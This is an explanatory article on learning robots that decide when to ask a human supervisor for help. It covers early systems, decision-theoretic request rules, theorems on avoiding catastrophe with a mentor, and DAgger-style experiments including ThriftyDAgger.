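# Robots that learn when to ask for human help, and why their behaviour is hard to validate in critical systems

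## What it means for a learning robot to ask for help

A robot that works on its own will eventually meet something it cannot handle, such as a door it cannot open, an object that slips out of its gripper or a road that the police have closed. One remedy is to keep a person on call whom the robot can ask for help. This saves labour, since one person can look after several robots that mostly run alone. It also moves a safety task from the person to the robot, which must now recognise early enough that it is about to fail. The person on call is the supervisor (theoretical papers often say "mentor"), and an intervention is any moment at which the supervisor advises, corrects or takes control of the robot.

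### Policies learned from data

A policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. In a learning robot, the policy is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Training sets the network's millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The network takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs a motor command, often many times a second. No engineer writes a rule such as "if the cup is wet, grip harder", and nobody can simply read such a rule out of the finished network.

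In imitation learning, a person steers the robot through a task, perhaps a few hundred times, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's action at each instant. Training then adjusts a neural network until its output for the same readings is close to the person's action. The known weakness is that small errors add up. If the gripper drifts a centimetre off the demonstrated path, the sensor readings no longer match any in the demonstrations, the network's next command is a little worse, and the drift grows.

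Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Designers define a reward, a number that goes up when the robot makes progress and down when it drops something or wastes time. Training makes the robot more likely to repeat actions that led to more total reward. A real robot breaks things while it experiments, so much of the training happens in simulation. In offline reinforcement learning, the robot learns from a fixed record of past trials. Designers can also make "ask the supervisor" one of the robot's actions and lower the reward each time the robot uses it.

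Both methods fit the policy to the situations in the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones the robot now meets, and it can be hard to notice from a test score. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated a robot arm that failed to put an object into a container because the container was closed, nearly full or out of reach. They trained an image classifier to identify the cause, and it was right 99.8% of the time, but 60.5% of the time from camera angles they had kept out of training. The classifier had learned to use the container's position in the image, which indicates the cause only while the camera stays in the same place. A network of this kind returns an answer for any image, even an unfamiliar one.

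### From supervised machines to robots that ask

A supervisor watching the robot can start an intervention when they see trouble, in which case safety depends on their attention. The robot can also start one by making a help request. Safety then depends on its request rule, which is the learned or fixed test it uses to decide whether to ask or carry on.

Supervisors can also respond in different ways. *Human Digital Twin (HDT) Driven Human-Cyber-Physical Systems* distinguishes direct control, in which the operator moves a machine that has no autonomy, from shared control, in which the operator and the robot divide the work, and supervisory control, in which the operator makes the high-level decisions and the robot executes them. Remote assistance is close to supervisory control because a distant person answers a question or suggests a path but does not steer. The distinction matters for safety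 because a robot that receives advice must carry it out with the same policy that ran into trouble. Under remote control, the person's reaction time and the delay on the radio link become part of the system.

In the 1940s, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms that copied an operator's hand movements to handle radioactive material inside a sealed cell. Direct control of this kind does not work for a machine on the moon controlled from earth, because commands and pictures arrive late. Sheridan and William Ferrell (1967) proposed a remote unit under computer control that would make limited decisions itself while people on earth supervised it. Two decades later, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan described supervisory control as a two-way exchange in which the person sends goals, constraints and plans, and the machine reports its accomplishments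 and difficulties. Detecting failures remained the person's job, however, and *Human control of AI systems* includes it under monitoring, one of the supervisor's five steps (planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning from experience).

Around 2000, researchers began studying handovers in systems with adjustable autonomy, which vary their own independence and pass a decision to someone else when that looks worthwhile. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes software assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group in California. Each assistant learned from its user's past answers which decisions to make alone and which to refer. At first, an assistant that referred a decision waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team added a five-minute limit, after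 which the assistant acted alone. One assistant then cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few training examples. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. These assistants were not robots, and their mistakes wasted only a few hours, but a learned handover rule had already failed in cases its examples did not cover. The team fixed the problem by having the assistants plan a whole sequence of handovers in advance, with explicit penalties for delay and for wrong decisions.

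Fong (2001), in *Collaborative Control*, based remote driving on a dialogue in which the vehicle asks its driver questions. Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, asker of questions*, watched eight volunteers drive such a robot through a cluttered laboratory for about an hour each. The questions helped the drivers understand what had gone wrong, but also wore them out. One driver compared the repeated questions to spam, and another began ignoring them until the robot refused to move. When the robot asked for a new temperature limit, a third driver set it very high to avoid being asked again. A study of eight people in one laboratory is too small to estimate how often these problems occur, but the last case shows that too many questions can make the answers less reliable as well as annoy the person answering.

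Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots had no arms, so they asked passers-by to press elevator buttons, as *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) describes. In *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010) had the robot ask for help if its probability of success was below a threshold. The probability was zero for opening a door, so the robot always asked. For driving, the probability depended on how well the robot knew its position, which it estimated from WiFi signals as a set of weighted guesses. The robot could ask when the guesses were too widely scattered, or when they implied different next moves, such as turning and going straight on.

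*CoBots* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2015) reports that four robots using this approach drove more than 1,000 km through office buildings in three years. A robot can get help only if someone is there to ask, so in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso), the robot travels to occupied offices to fetch a helper when nobody is by the elevator. The humanoid in *A Humanoid Robot Asks Humans for Help to Navigate Elevators* (Arlt, Reister and colleagues) still uses the idea, operating the elevator itself where conditions allow and otherwise asking for help.

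CoBot differs from today's learning robots in where the probability comes from. Its designers knew what the robot could be unsure about (its position on a map of a building they worked in) and specified how to measure that uncertainty. A robot with a learned policy usually has to learn to estimate its probability of success during training as well.

### When a request is worth its cost

Each time a request rule decides, one of four things happens.

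| | The robot asks | The robot carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **It needed help** | justified request | missed request |
| **It would have managed alone** | needless request | justified silence |

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) points out that needless requests add to the supervisor's workload and slow the team down, while late ones can lead to long stoppages or unrecoverable failures. Needless requests are also harder to detect than missed ones. A missed request ends in a failure that somebody can record, but once a supervisor has stepped in, there is usually no way to find out what the robot would have done alone.

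Before the event the robot cannot know which row of the table it is in, and can only work with chances. The rational rule is then to ask when

> (chance of failure alone − chance of failure with help) × cost of failure > cost of asking.

The benefit of asking for help depends on the robot's chance of failure minus the supervisor's, and the subtraction is easy to overlook. A robot with a 30% chance of failure should not ask a supervisor who would fail just as often.

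Suppose a failure carries a penalty of 10,000 and a request for help carries a penalty of 5 on the same scale, and assume for simplicity that help removes the risk altogether. The robot should ask whenever its chance of failing alone exceeds 5/10,000 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Now suppose that in an unfamiliar situation it estimates this chance at 0.0001 when the true value is 0.05. It calculates the expected penalty of continuing alone as 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1, which is less than 5, so it does not ask. The robot has followed the rule correctly, but the true expected penalty is 0.05 × 10,000 = 500, a hundred times the penalty for asking. The opposite error is much less harmful, since a robot that estimates 0.05 when the true chance is 0.0001 accepts a penalty of 5 to avoid an expected penalty of 1.

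An average failure rate can hide a serious mistake. If one task in a thousand is unfamiliar, and the true risk in the other 999 really is 0.0001, the failure rate over all tasks is about 0.00015. That is comfortably below the threshold and close to what the policy estimated. By the measure engineers call calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of success, this robot looks nearly sound. Yet the one unfamiliar task in a thousand accounts for a third of all expected failures.

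The rule can also allow for mistakes by the helper. Pathak and Krishna assign a penalty of 1 to a correct repair after a failure, a further 10 to a wrong repair and 3 to a question. A script stands in for the human. It names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the average penalty is 7.0 for acting on it and 5.4 for asking, so the robot should ask. At 80% accuracy the penalties are 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so it should act. The threshold is about 59%. If the penalty for a question is 1, the robot should ask at any accuracy below 82%, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask. Pathak and Krishna do not claim that the threshold is new, since it goes back to older work on the value of information. Their contribution is to measure how accurate the robot's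 diagnoses are.

Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models, networks that take in pictures and text and reply in text, and found that the models' stated confidence was unrelated to whether their diagnoses were right. The models could decline to diagnose by choosing "cannot be determined" from a list of answers. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested this way, moving that option from the end of the list to the beginning cut refusals from 78–100% to 0–6%. The models also did not ask less often when the penalty for a question was four times as high. These results are direct evidence that a robot able to ask for help can do so for reasons unrelated to need, though the percentages may not carry over to other systems because the tests used mid-sized models in a simulator.

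Calculating whether to ask for help is easy once a robot has an estimate of the risk. Estimating the risk is harder, especially in unfamiliar situations, where the policy has had the least to learn from. Designers can obtain this estimate in several ways. Jiang and colleagues, for example, train a request rule on records of which past interventions helped.

### The terms of safety engineering

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include driverless cars, surgical robots and inspection machines in nuclear plants. Before such a system goes into use, engineers check whether it meets its written requirements (verification) and whether it does what people need in the real setting (validation). Validation is needed because the requirements may be wrong or incomplete.

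*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm designed to grasp space debris. Engineers had formalised 20 requirements for it, including some on collision avoidance and grip force. Some requirements that looked satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware when the engineers moved to a physical testbed. The workshop report also says that autonomy makes a system's behaviour harder to predict in critical uses like this one, and it treats the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved problem.

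Engineers narrow the task by specifying an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a driverless taxi, these might be certain districts of one city, speeds up to a stated limit, and weather short of heavy snow. A situation can fall within the domain and still be unfamiliar to the policy. For example, the training data may contain nothing like a lorry on its side across a dry street at noon.

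Designers provide a safe stop for cases that neither the robot nor a supervisor resolves. This is a fallback state, such as pulling over to the kerb, which regulators call a minimal risk condition. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a drone that inspects mines, where there is no satellite positioning. If the drone loses its signal, it should retrace its path and land. A robot that asks for help needs such a state while it waits for an answer and in case none comes. The safe stop must also suit the location, since a car that stops on a railway crossing is still in danger.

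A learned rule for requesting help does not fit this scheme well. To verify a requirement such as "Ask whenever the risk of failure exceeds 0.0005", an engineer would have to compare the network's estimate with the true risk in every situation the robot might meet, and nobody has a list of those situations or their risks. Engineers who validate the robot by trial have to find the unfamiliar cases before they can count how often it does not ask for help in them.

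## What theorems say about asking for help safely

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing the agent has observed distinguishes the two, and it can't try either one without committing to the result permanently.

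*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes the same point with two possible worlds. In one, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, while taking action b even once leaves the agent earning 0 forever. In the other, a and b swap roles. An algorithm that does well in one world does badly in the other, so none can guarantee a good result in both. More computing power would not help, because the agent lacks information about which world it is in.

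Most guarantees in learning theory assume either that the agent can recover from any state or that it returns to its starting point after every episode. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), for example, bounds the total reward an agent loses while it discovers states it did not know existed, but the agent starts afresh each episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such settings eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. That may be tolerable in a simulator, but a robot arm that has pushed an object off a table, an example from *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), needs somebody to pick the object up. A surgical robot may do harm that nobody can repair.

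The missing information has to come from somewhere other than trial and error. In the theorems below it comes from the supervisor, or mentor.

### The chance of getting through a whole run

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) defines catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including the crash of a robotic vehicle as well as larger disasters. At each step, the agent observes its situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. Multiplying these payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

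The product of per-step safety probabilities shrinks quickly as the number of steps grows. A robot making ten decisions a second completes 10,000 steps in under 17 minutes. Over that many steps, a per-step probability of 0.9999 gives an overall chance of staying safe of 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37. A per-step probability of 0.999999 gives about 0.99.

The agent never observes these payoffs. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody finds out that there was no crash, but not how likely one was. The agent therefore learns about risk only from the mentor's answers.

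Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the mentor. The simplest version is the mentor's product minus the agent's, which is 0.99 − 0.37 = 0.62 if the mentor has the higher per-step safety above and the agent the lower. Plaut and colleagues use a stricter version, the difference between the logarithms of the two products. If the mentor has a 1% chance of surviving and the agent a 0.01% chance, the agent is a hundred times less likely to survive, but the plain difference is only 0.0099, while the difference in natural logarithms is 4.6.

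Learning theory usually requires only that average regret per step goes to zero. An agent can meet that standard while making 100 serious mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million, since the rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%. When a single mistake can be irreversible, the total matters, so Plaut and colleagues require total regret to approach zero as the planned run gets longer. They also require the agent to become self-sufficient, meaning the share of steps on which it asks for help must approach zero.

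### Why asking less and less can fail

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any agent that asks for help on a share of steps that approaches zero as the run gets longer will, in the worst case, have a chance of avoiding catastrophe that also approaches zero. This holds even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe.

The proof constructs a world in which each situation is a number between 0 and 1 and the agent has two possible actions. The range is divided into equal sections, and a coin toss for each section determines which action is right there. The right action is perfectly safe, while the wrong one is harmless at the edges of a section and slightly risky in the middle. The mentor knows the result of every toss, but an answer in one section gives no information about the others, so the agent can only guess in a section where it has never asked.

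There must be too many sections for the agent to ask in all of them, but not so many that each is too narrow for risk to build up, because the model limits how fast risk can change from one situation to the next. The proof sets the number of sections to the square root of the product of requests and steps. With 10,000 requests in a million steps, that makes 100,000 sections, of which at least 90,000 never contain a request. The agent guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. If risk can change by at most one unit per unit of distance, each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 2.5 in a million, but together the wrong guesses reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about a third. With a million requests in a billion steps, that chance is about 2%.

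The agent in this world fails because it accumulates small risks that it cannot detect, even though no single decision is especially dangerous. The construction also depends on a mentor whose policy becomes more complex as the run gets longer. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible mentor, but it does not imply that a particular robot will fail, because real mentors may be simpler.

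### What makes a guarantee possible

The positive theorem adds two restrictions. One is local generalization, the assumption that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, for any two situations x and x′,

> |safety in x of the mentor's action for x − safety in x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where L is a fixed number. If a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location is probably safe too. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails for a distance based on size alone, and the two spots have to count as far apart. Without local generalization, Plaut and colleagues show, a guarantee is impossible even when the mentor is easy to learn from.

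The other restriction is that the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A standard measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension. When there are two possible actions, this is the largest number of situations for which every combination of actions matches some rule in the class. The class of rules "brake if the obstacle is nearer than c metres", with c unknown, has a VC dimension of 1. For example, no rule in this class brakes for an obstacle at 20 metres but not for one at 10 metres.

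The theorem does not cover every class with a low VC dimension if an adversary can choose each situation exactly. Once the agent has seen the mentor brake at 10 metres and drive on at 20, the adversary can present 15, then the midpoint of whichever gap remains, and so force mistakes without end. The theorem therefore requires either that the adversary control only a spread-out probability distribution from which the situation is drawn, or that the class have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that limits the mistakes even an exact adversary can force. The braking rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension. It is still unknown whether a finite VC dimension is enough against a full adversary.

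The algorithm begins with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the class, and gives them equal weight. At each step it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor regardless of the situation and reduces the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and notes the action this candidate proposes.
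3. It searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
4. If even the most similar one is farther away than a set threshold, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
5. If there is one within the threshold, it takes the proposed action without asking.

Familiarity here depends on the action as well as the situation. If a robot has stored a hundred cases close to the present one, and the mentor slowed down in all of them, the robot still has to ask before it speeds up.

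The random requests limit how often the agent's choice differs from the mentor's, and the distance test for familiarity limits the harm from each difference. Multiplying the two gives a limit on total harm that approaches zero as runs get longer. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help also approaches zero. The designer has to set the test's threshold from the planned length of the run, so a robot intended for a longer working life needs a stricter test from the start.

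### Irreversible decisions and the price in requests

This model compares the agent with the mentor in the situations the agent meets, which is too lenient on the agent once actions affect what happens next. An agent that has chosen Hell would look no worse than a mentor placed there with it, because every action there is equally bad. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, by Plaut and colleagues, instead lets the agent and the mentor start from the same state and follow separate paths. The agent now has to collect reward as well as avoid catastrophe, and nobody ever resets it.

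The proof splits the lost reward into two parts. One comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches, and the other from reaching worse states. The second part can be large, because a single irreversible departure from the mentor's path may reduce the reward on every remaining step, but it is at most the number of steps times the regret in the earlier model. If that regret approaches zero, the average reward lost per step does too. The agent can use the same distance test as before.

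For a run of T steps in a state space with n dimensions, the number of requests grows no faster than

> T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

ignoring constants. The same exponent applies to the total reward lost, with an extra logarithmic factor. It does not apply to the risk of catastrophe in the earlier model, for which the corresponding limit shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), again with a logarithmic factor.

| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Requests in a million steps |
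|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 |
| 100 | 201/202 | 930,000 |

With ten dimensions, the limit is 530,000 requests in a million steps, so the agent may ask for help on more than half of them. The limit falls to one step in ten only after 10^22 steps. The risk term shrinks just as slowly. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 dimensions if the state includes each joint's angle and speed, and a camera would add more.

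These figures are upper limits, and an agent in a forgiving environment may ask far less. The limits can also be large because their constants include the complexity of the policy class and the spread of the states raised to the power n. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the limits grow barely more slowly than T when n is large, and they do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. The limits are high partly because the agent starts with no data and has to cover the whole space with requests. They expect that starting with recorded examples, which robots trained by imitation already have, could improve the limits considerably.

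### Agents that keep a list of possible worlds

An older approach uses explicit hypotheses instead of distance. Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. The advisor never enters a trap, so an action that passes is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list. If the action fails the check, the agent delegates the decision to the advisor.

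This approach needs far fewer requests. Their number grows as the fourth root of the effective planning horizon, which gives about 32 for a million steps if constant factors are ignored, but those factors rise steeply with the number of hypotheses. The agent can also outperform its advisor, who needs only to avoid traps and have some minimum chance of choosing the best action. However, the designer has to write down a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one. For a robot in a warehouse, one of them would have to describe the floor, the loads and the people correctly.

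Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of world-models, large enough to include every world a computer program could simulate. Their agent takes the most probable models until they cover a set fraction of its belief, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. It defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero. In the long run, its policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and its chance of deferring approaches zero.

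They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers never thought to describe that event. One possible world-model matches the real world exactly until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, no observation can favour the true model over this one. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep this model under consideration, any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero.

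This can require extreme pessimism. If that model starts with a probability of one in a million, limiting the chance of failure to 1% requires the agent to consider models covering 99.999999% of its belief. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as an idealisation that nobody can compute for a rich set of models. Their performance results hold only in the limit, and they give no figure for how long the agent takes to approach it.

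Both approaches resemble the framework that Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). Their learner may answer "I don't know" a limited number of times, but every prediction it makes must be accurate. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 candidate rules is right. A learner that predicts only when all the surviving rules agree will never be wrong, but it may have to say "I don't know" 999 times, since each answer it receives may eliminate just one rule. A learner that follows the majority makes at most nine mistakes, because every mistake eliminates at least half the surviving rules. That is acceptable if each mistake only wastes a little time, but not if one can destroy the robot. *Reliable Active Apprenticeship Learning* (Hanneke, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a related learner that must behave optimally in an unknown environment and can query an expert. It shows that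 the best achievable guarantee depends on another measure of the policy class's complexity, its eluder dimension.

### The assumptions applied to a physical robot

Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor who makes mistakes, but their guarantee only compares the robot with that mentor. If the mentor has a 99.99% chance of acting safely at each step, a robot that matches it perfectly has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely. They argue that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such mentor exists, perhaps nobody should deploy the system. Kosoy's condition is stricter because the advisor must never enter a trap.

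The model of Plaut and colleagues also assumes a mentor who always gives the same answer in the same situation. A person who is tired or misreads a camera image may answer differently, and records from deployed robots include wrong answers from real supervisors. The distance test cannot catch these mistakes, so it stores a wrong answer as an example of safe behaviour and can then approve the same action in every situation nearby.

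Cohen and Hutter are also concerned that people who monitor a system and step in when they see danger may not recognise the start of a harmful sequence of actions, even if they would be very unlikely to carry it out themselves. In all these models of asking for help, the mentor chooses the action, so a supervisor who only approves the robot's own plan gives weaker protection than the theorems assume.

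The models assume no delay, so when the agent asks for help, the mentor's action takes effect within the same step. If a remote helper takes five seconds to answer, a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres before the answer arrives. A robot arm above a table can usually freeze and wait, so the assumption does little harm there. For a car in moving traffic or a drone with a low battery, waiting is itself risky, and the theorems do not cover that risk unless the robot can stop safely whenever it asks.

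The similarity measure is the hardest assumption to satisfy. The algorithm does not need the value of L or information about how its situation is encoded, but it needs correct distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. Researchers do not yet know whether existing detectors measure the kind of distance that local generalization requires. A dry floor and a wet one may look almost identical to a camera but carry very different risks for a walking robot. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the robot observes the full state, so the input would have to include a child hidden behind a parked van.

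Engineers can learn a distance from data, but the data come from situations the robot has already met. If the distance depends on an incidental feature, like the container position that misled Pathak and Krishna's classifier, it could place a new situation close to an old one, and the robot would carry on without asking.

*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) uses a practical test similar to the distance test during training. The robot requests an expert's action when its current state is too far from the K-th nearest of the states the expert has already labelled. Conformal prediction, a statistical method with its own guarantees, sets the threshold. But if the distance measure puts the wet floor close to the dry one, any threshold loose enough to let the robot work alone on the dry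 floor will probably also let it walk onto the wet one without asking.

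## Robot experiments on learning when to hand over control

Engineers were testing request rules on robots well before these theorems. In 2007, Chernova and Veloso published an algorithm that measures a robot's confidence partly by how far its situation is from the nearest demonstrated one, and hands control to a person when confidence is too low (Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues, 2025, *ASKDAGGER*). Such measures work poorly on inputs with many dimensions, according to *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025). Camera images are inputs of this kind. Most later request rules use neural networks to judge when a robot needs help, and many of them developed from DAgger, an algorithm that originally had a different purpose.

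### Drift, and how DAgger repairs it

A robot trained only to imitate demonstrations drifts off the demonstrated path because standard training methods treat examples as independent, while each movement the robot makes changes what it senses next.

Suppose a policy makes a mistake on one step in a thousand while its situation is familiar, but after the first mistake it never returns to a familiar situation and gets every later step wrong. On average, it will get about 5 steps wrong in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the task's length almost quadruples the number of wrong steps. If the policy could recover after a single step, it would average 0.1 wrong steps in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

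Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published the standard repair in 2011. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects examples in the situations that the robot itself gets into:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the robot attempt the task with this policy.
3. Have an expert label the situations the robot met with the right action for each.
4. Add the labels to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

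If the robot tends to stop 2 cm to the left of a cup, the data will soon contain that position together with the correction "move right". But the expert has to label everything, and an unfinished policy controls the robot while the data is being collected. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) add in *ThriftyDAgger* that people find it hard to name the right action in situations they would never have got into themselves, unless they can take the controls.

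In HG-DAgger (2019), the "human-gated" version of DAgger, a person watches the robot, takes over when they see trouble, and hands back control when it has passed. Their actions while in control become new training data. Developers still use this method, for example in *DeMaVLA* (2026), which describes a robot that folds clothes. But someone has to watch the robot all the time, so the method saves little labour during training.

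### Disagreement as a reason to ask

SafeDAgger (Zhang and Cho, 2017) lets the robot decide when the expert intervenes. It trains a classifier to predict whether the policy's next action will be close to the expert's. If the classifier predicts a large difference, the expert takes over. According to Hoque and colleagues, the threshold that Zhang and Cho recommend marks about 20% of situations as unsafe in practice. Control can also pass back and forth many times during one task.

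EnsembleDAgger (2019) trains several policy networks, each on a different random sample of the demonstrations, and measures how much their outputs disagree. The networks should give similar outputs in situations with many examples, but nothing in the data makes them agree in situations with none. The algorithm therefore treats a wide spread of outputs as a sign of an unfamiliar situation.

LazyDAgger (2021) keeps SafeDAgger's classifier but adds a stricter test for returning control to the robot. The robot asks for help when the predicted difference between its action and the expert's exceeds one threshold, and regains control only when the actual difference falls below a much lower one. The algorithm can measure the actual difference during an intervention because it has the expert's action and can calculate the action the policy would have taken. The gap between the thresholds is meant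 to keep control from switching back and forth too often.

Hoque and colleagues argue that neither signal is enough by itself. A large difference from the expert hardly matters while a gripper moves through empty air, but a small one can make a grasp fail. A familiar situation can also be difficult, such as moving a fork towards someone's mouth.

### ThriftyDAgger's two scores

ThriftyDAgger calculates a novelty score and a risk score at every step. The novelty score comes from five policy networks trained on different samples of the human's actions. An action is a list of numbers, such as movements along three axes. The algorithm calculates the variance of each number across the five networks and averages the results. If the networks propose forward movements of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 cm, the variance is 0.004. If they propose 3, −2, 1, 0 and 4 cm, it is 4.56.

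The risk score comes from a separate network that estimates the policy's chance of completing the task from the current situation:

> risk = 1 − estimated chance of success

This network's training target is 1 for a situation where the task is complete. For any other situation, the target is 0.9999 times the network's own estimate for the situation that came next. Over many rounds of training, high estimates spread back from the goal to the situations that usually lead to it. The factor of 0.9999 makes a distant success count slightly less than a near one, though even 175 steps reduce the estimate by less than 2%.

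The user chooses a budget for requests, such as 1% of steps. The algorithm then sets each threshold so that 1% of the scores from all the situations the robot has visited lie above it. In one experiment with this budget, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

The conditions for asking and handing back are deliberately unequal:

- The robot asks if its novelty score or its risk score is above the threshold.
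- The human hands back only when the policy's action is close to their own and the risk score is below the median of past situations.

After each episode, the algorithm retrains the policy on all the human's actions so far, updates the risk network and recalculates the thresholds.

A budget makes it easy to plan a supervisor's day, but it doesn't account for how the burden of a request compares with the harm of a failure. Luijkx and colleagues object that it fixes the rate of requests however well the robot performs. With a 1% budget, a nearly perfect robot still asks for help in the 1% of situations with the highest scores. If 5% of a robot's situations are dangerous, the same budget may cover only some of them.

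### What ThriftyDAgger's experiments measured

In the main simulated experiment, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Each method started with 30 demonstrations and then had 10,000 steps of practice with a human available. The simulator paused until the human pressed a key, so reaction time did not affect the results. In the table below, the counts of interventions and human actions are averages over successful training episodes.

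| Method | Who starts | Interventions | Human actions | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | robot | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | human | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73/100 | 20/20 |

Plain imitation with 45 demonstrations succeeded 24 times in 100. When Hoque and colleagues removed either the novelty score or the risk score, ThriftyDAgger's success rate without human help fell from 73 to 49 in 100, so both scores contributed. The 20 successes out of 20 are less conclusive than they look, because a system that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding every time.

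ThriftyDAgger interrupted the human less often than HG-DAgger, but each interruption lasted much longer. Over all of training, it collected about 4,150 human actions, compared with 1,700 for HG-DAgger. Some of its lead may therefore come from having more than twice as much new data rather than from better timing. In a second simulated task, stacking blocks, ThriftyDAgger again used more human actions, and the two methods performed about equally well, with 52 and 56 successes in 100.

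Hoque and colleagues also tested a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs using only small camera images. They compared three methods, starting from 25 demonstrations. Working alone, the robot succeeded in 0 of 15 attempts after plain imitation, 10 after HG-DAgger and 12 after ThriftyDAgger. With human help available, it succeeded in all 15 attempts with both interactive methods. A fixed rule in the software kept the gripper at least 1 cm from the centre of each peg, so collision avoidance did not depend on the rule for requesting help.

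During training, ThriftyDAgger failed more often than HG-DAgger. Across the ring, block and cable tasks, 21 of its 227 training episodes failed although a human was available, compared with 1 of 228 for HG-DAgger. Not every failure means the robot missed a request for help, since the human can take over in time and still not finish the task. Even so, the difference suggests that a person who watches one robot continuously notices trouble that the two scores miss.

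That advantage disappeared when one person had to watch three robots. Ten people aged 18 to 37 supervised three simulated robots on the ring task, using each of four methods in random order. With the methods in which the robot asks for help, they played a card-matching game until they heard a chime telling them to step in. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead of playing the game.

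| Method | Tasks completed | Interventions | Card pairs found | Seconds at the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 | 448 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 | 415 |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | no game | 533 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 | 365 |

ThriftyDAgger's robots completed 80% more tasks than those of the next best methods, and its users found 58% more pairs than LazyDAgger's. Participants found it hard to keep track of three robots at once with HG-DAgger. SafeDAgger frustrated them because it seemed to ask repeatedly in very similar situations, much as Fong's robot had annoyed its drivers two decades earlier. The study is good evidence that a selective request rule saves users' attention, but weaker evidence about safety, since a robot's mistake in this simulator only wasted time.

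### Learning from the expert's corrections

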